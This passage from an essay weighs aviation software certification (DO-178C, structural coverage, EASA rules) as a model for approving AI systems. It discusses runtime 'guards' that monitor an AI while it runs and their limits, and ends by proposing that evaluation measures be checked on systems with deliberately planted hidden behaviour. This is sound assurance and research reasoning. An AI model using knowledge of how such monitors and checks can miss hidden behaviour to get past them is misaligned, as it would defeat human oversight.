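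Better documents would help, especially if testers derived tests from them. But even a complete system prompt is only a requirement, and a model may not follow it. Randomness is not the main obstacle. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the outputs of learned components are neither random nor unpredictable, and that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. Engineers can remove the randomness that many language models use when choosing words, but they still could not trace the weights to requirements.

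A third objection is that aviation approves level D software without structural coverage. This objection limits the argument to critical uses, where its conclusion already applies. For an assistant that sorts holiday photos, passing a good set of tests may well be enough.

Assigning a level to a general-purpose model is harder. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft, so the level depends on what the software does in that aircraft. A model's developer does not know all its uses, and if the level depended on the worst foreseeable one, a model that can operate a computer might need a high level even though most of its work is harmless. Leaving the assessment to the company that decides on the use would make more sense, provided the developer supplies enough evidence. That company would also have to consider scale, because,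 as Bloomfield and Rushby warn, minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them in a vast number of places.

Regulators license pilots largely on their behaviour, which defenders of black-box evaluation can also cite as a precedent. But a flying test is informative partly because examiners know much about how other people with similar training behave. An autopilot that flew the same test perfectly would not receive a captain's licence, and its software would have to go through DO-178C. The examiners' confidence in a pilot who passes therefore depends on the pilot being human, even though they never examine the pilot's brain.

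### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

The most important practical objection is that there is no accepted method for relating tests to a neural network's internals. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares approval of the most advanced AI models with approval of aircraft types, which involves inspections and thousands of hours of flight tests. It says the question for AI is how reliably anyone can create the necessary evaluations. If approval depends on a method that does not exist, the requirement is effectively a ban.

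EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A and B, which cover the most critical aircraft functions. A learned system might prevent accidents that conventional software or human operators would not, and a regulator that waits for perfect evidence gives up that benefit. But aviation also withholds approval from any other new technology until someone produces adequate evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA plans to gain experience first in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

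A company can also reduce how much it needs to know about the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for AI. They therefore recommend several layers of defence and the use of "guards", simpler systems that check the AI system while it runs.

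Suppose a neural network controls the valves in a chemical plant. A short conventional program could reject any setting that would take the pressure above a safe limit. Engineers could test that program against its requirements and measure its structural coverage, while treating the network as a black box. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with a nuclear reactor, where operators can monitor safety from a few measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow.

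Guards work best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. No short program can check whether a chatbot's medical advice is right for a particular patient. A second AI model could check it, but the two models might make the same mistakes. For uses like this, the objection remains largely unanswered.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution called guaranteed safe AI. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier would produce a proof or a reliable limit on the probability of harm. They argue that AI systems as critical as aircraft should meet standards at least as strict. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped engineers reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

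The guarantee would cover the AI system together with the components around it, so it might not always require understanding the AI's internals. But it would depend on the model of the world. A proof about the 737 MAX software would have been worthless if the mathematical model assumed that the sensor always gave the correct angle. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related criticism that guaranteed safe AI explicitly addresses only three of their eight steps and omits hazard analysis and the checking of safety requirements, which are among the most difficult and failure-prone steps.

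### What carries over to new architectures

MC/DC measures test coverage for programs with explicit logic, and no one can say what measure would suit a kind of AI system that does not exist yet. Hayhurst and colleagues describe structural coverage analysis as establishing traceability between the code structure and the tests. The broader requirement is that developers should identify what determines a system's behaviour, show how their evidence relates to it and account for anything the evidence does not cover. Aviation already does this in different ways for different technologies.

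| What determines the behaviour | How developers relate their evidence to it |
|---|---|
| Source code | Measure which statements, decisions or conditions the tests exercised |
| Instructions added by a compiler | At level A, find any that do not trace to the source code and verify them |
| A data file, such as the horn's volume table | Check that the contents are correct and complete |
| Code with a formal proof | Show that the requirements are complete, and look for unintended data flow and surplus code |
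| Trained weights | Check the data and the training process as well as the trained model, and exclude the most critical uses |

The last row is the least settled, because checking data and training is only an indirect way to examine what the weights do. This broader reading of the precedent is an inference from these examples, and DO-178C does not state it as a principle for AI.

A future assistant might keep notes on its work and reread them before every answer. Evaluators could test it with the same questions they give current models, but its answers would depend partly on the notes, so an assistant that passed on Monday might behave differently by Friday. Its developer would have to record which notes were present during the test, try the assistant with other plausible notes, and decide which changes to the notes require a new test.

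DO-330, aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, offers a useful model for that last decision. As Zietsman explains, a developer can reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged environment without qualifying it again. If only the environment changes, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the developer must analyse which earlier evidence remains valid and renew the rest. EASA takes a similar approach to learned components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an approved model's certification does not automatically carry over when the hardware or software that runs it changes, so the developer must do a new analysis.

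Evaluators also need a reason to think that a new measure is informative. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measures from the more useful claim that people draw from it. For example, engineers may measure that tests achieved MC/DC without finding errors, and conclude that the program has no unreachable code. An established theory of what MC/DC shows supports that conclusion. An AI evaluator may similarly measure that a model refused 4,600 dangerous requests and conclude that it will refuse such requests in service, but has no comparable theory to justify this.

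Without such a theory, a developer could satisfy the demand with an impressive but meaningless number, as early measures of neuron coverage showed. A reasonable precaution would be to test any proposed measure on systems with deliberately planted hidden behaviour. If the measure gives the same score whether or not the tests have triggered that behaviour, it cannot do for the new architecture what coverage does for the horn program.
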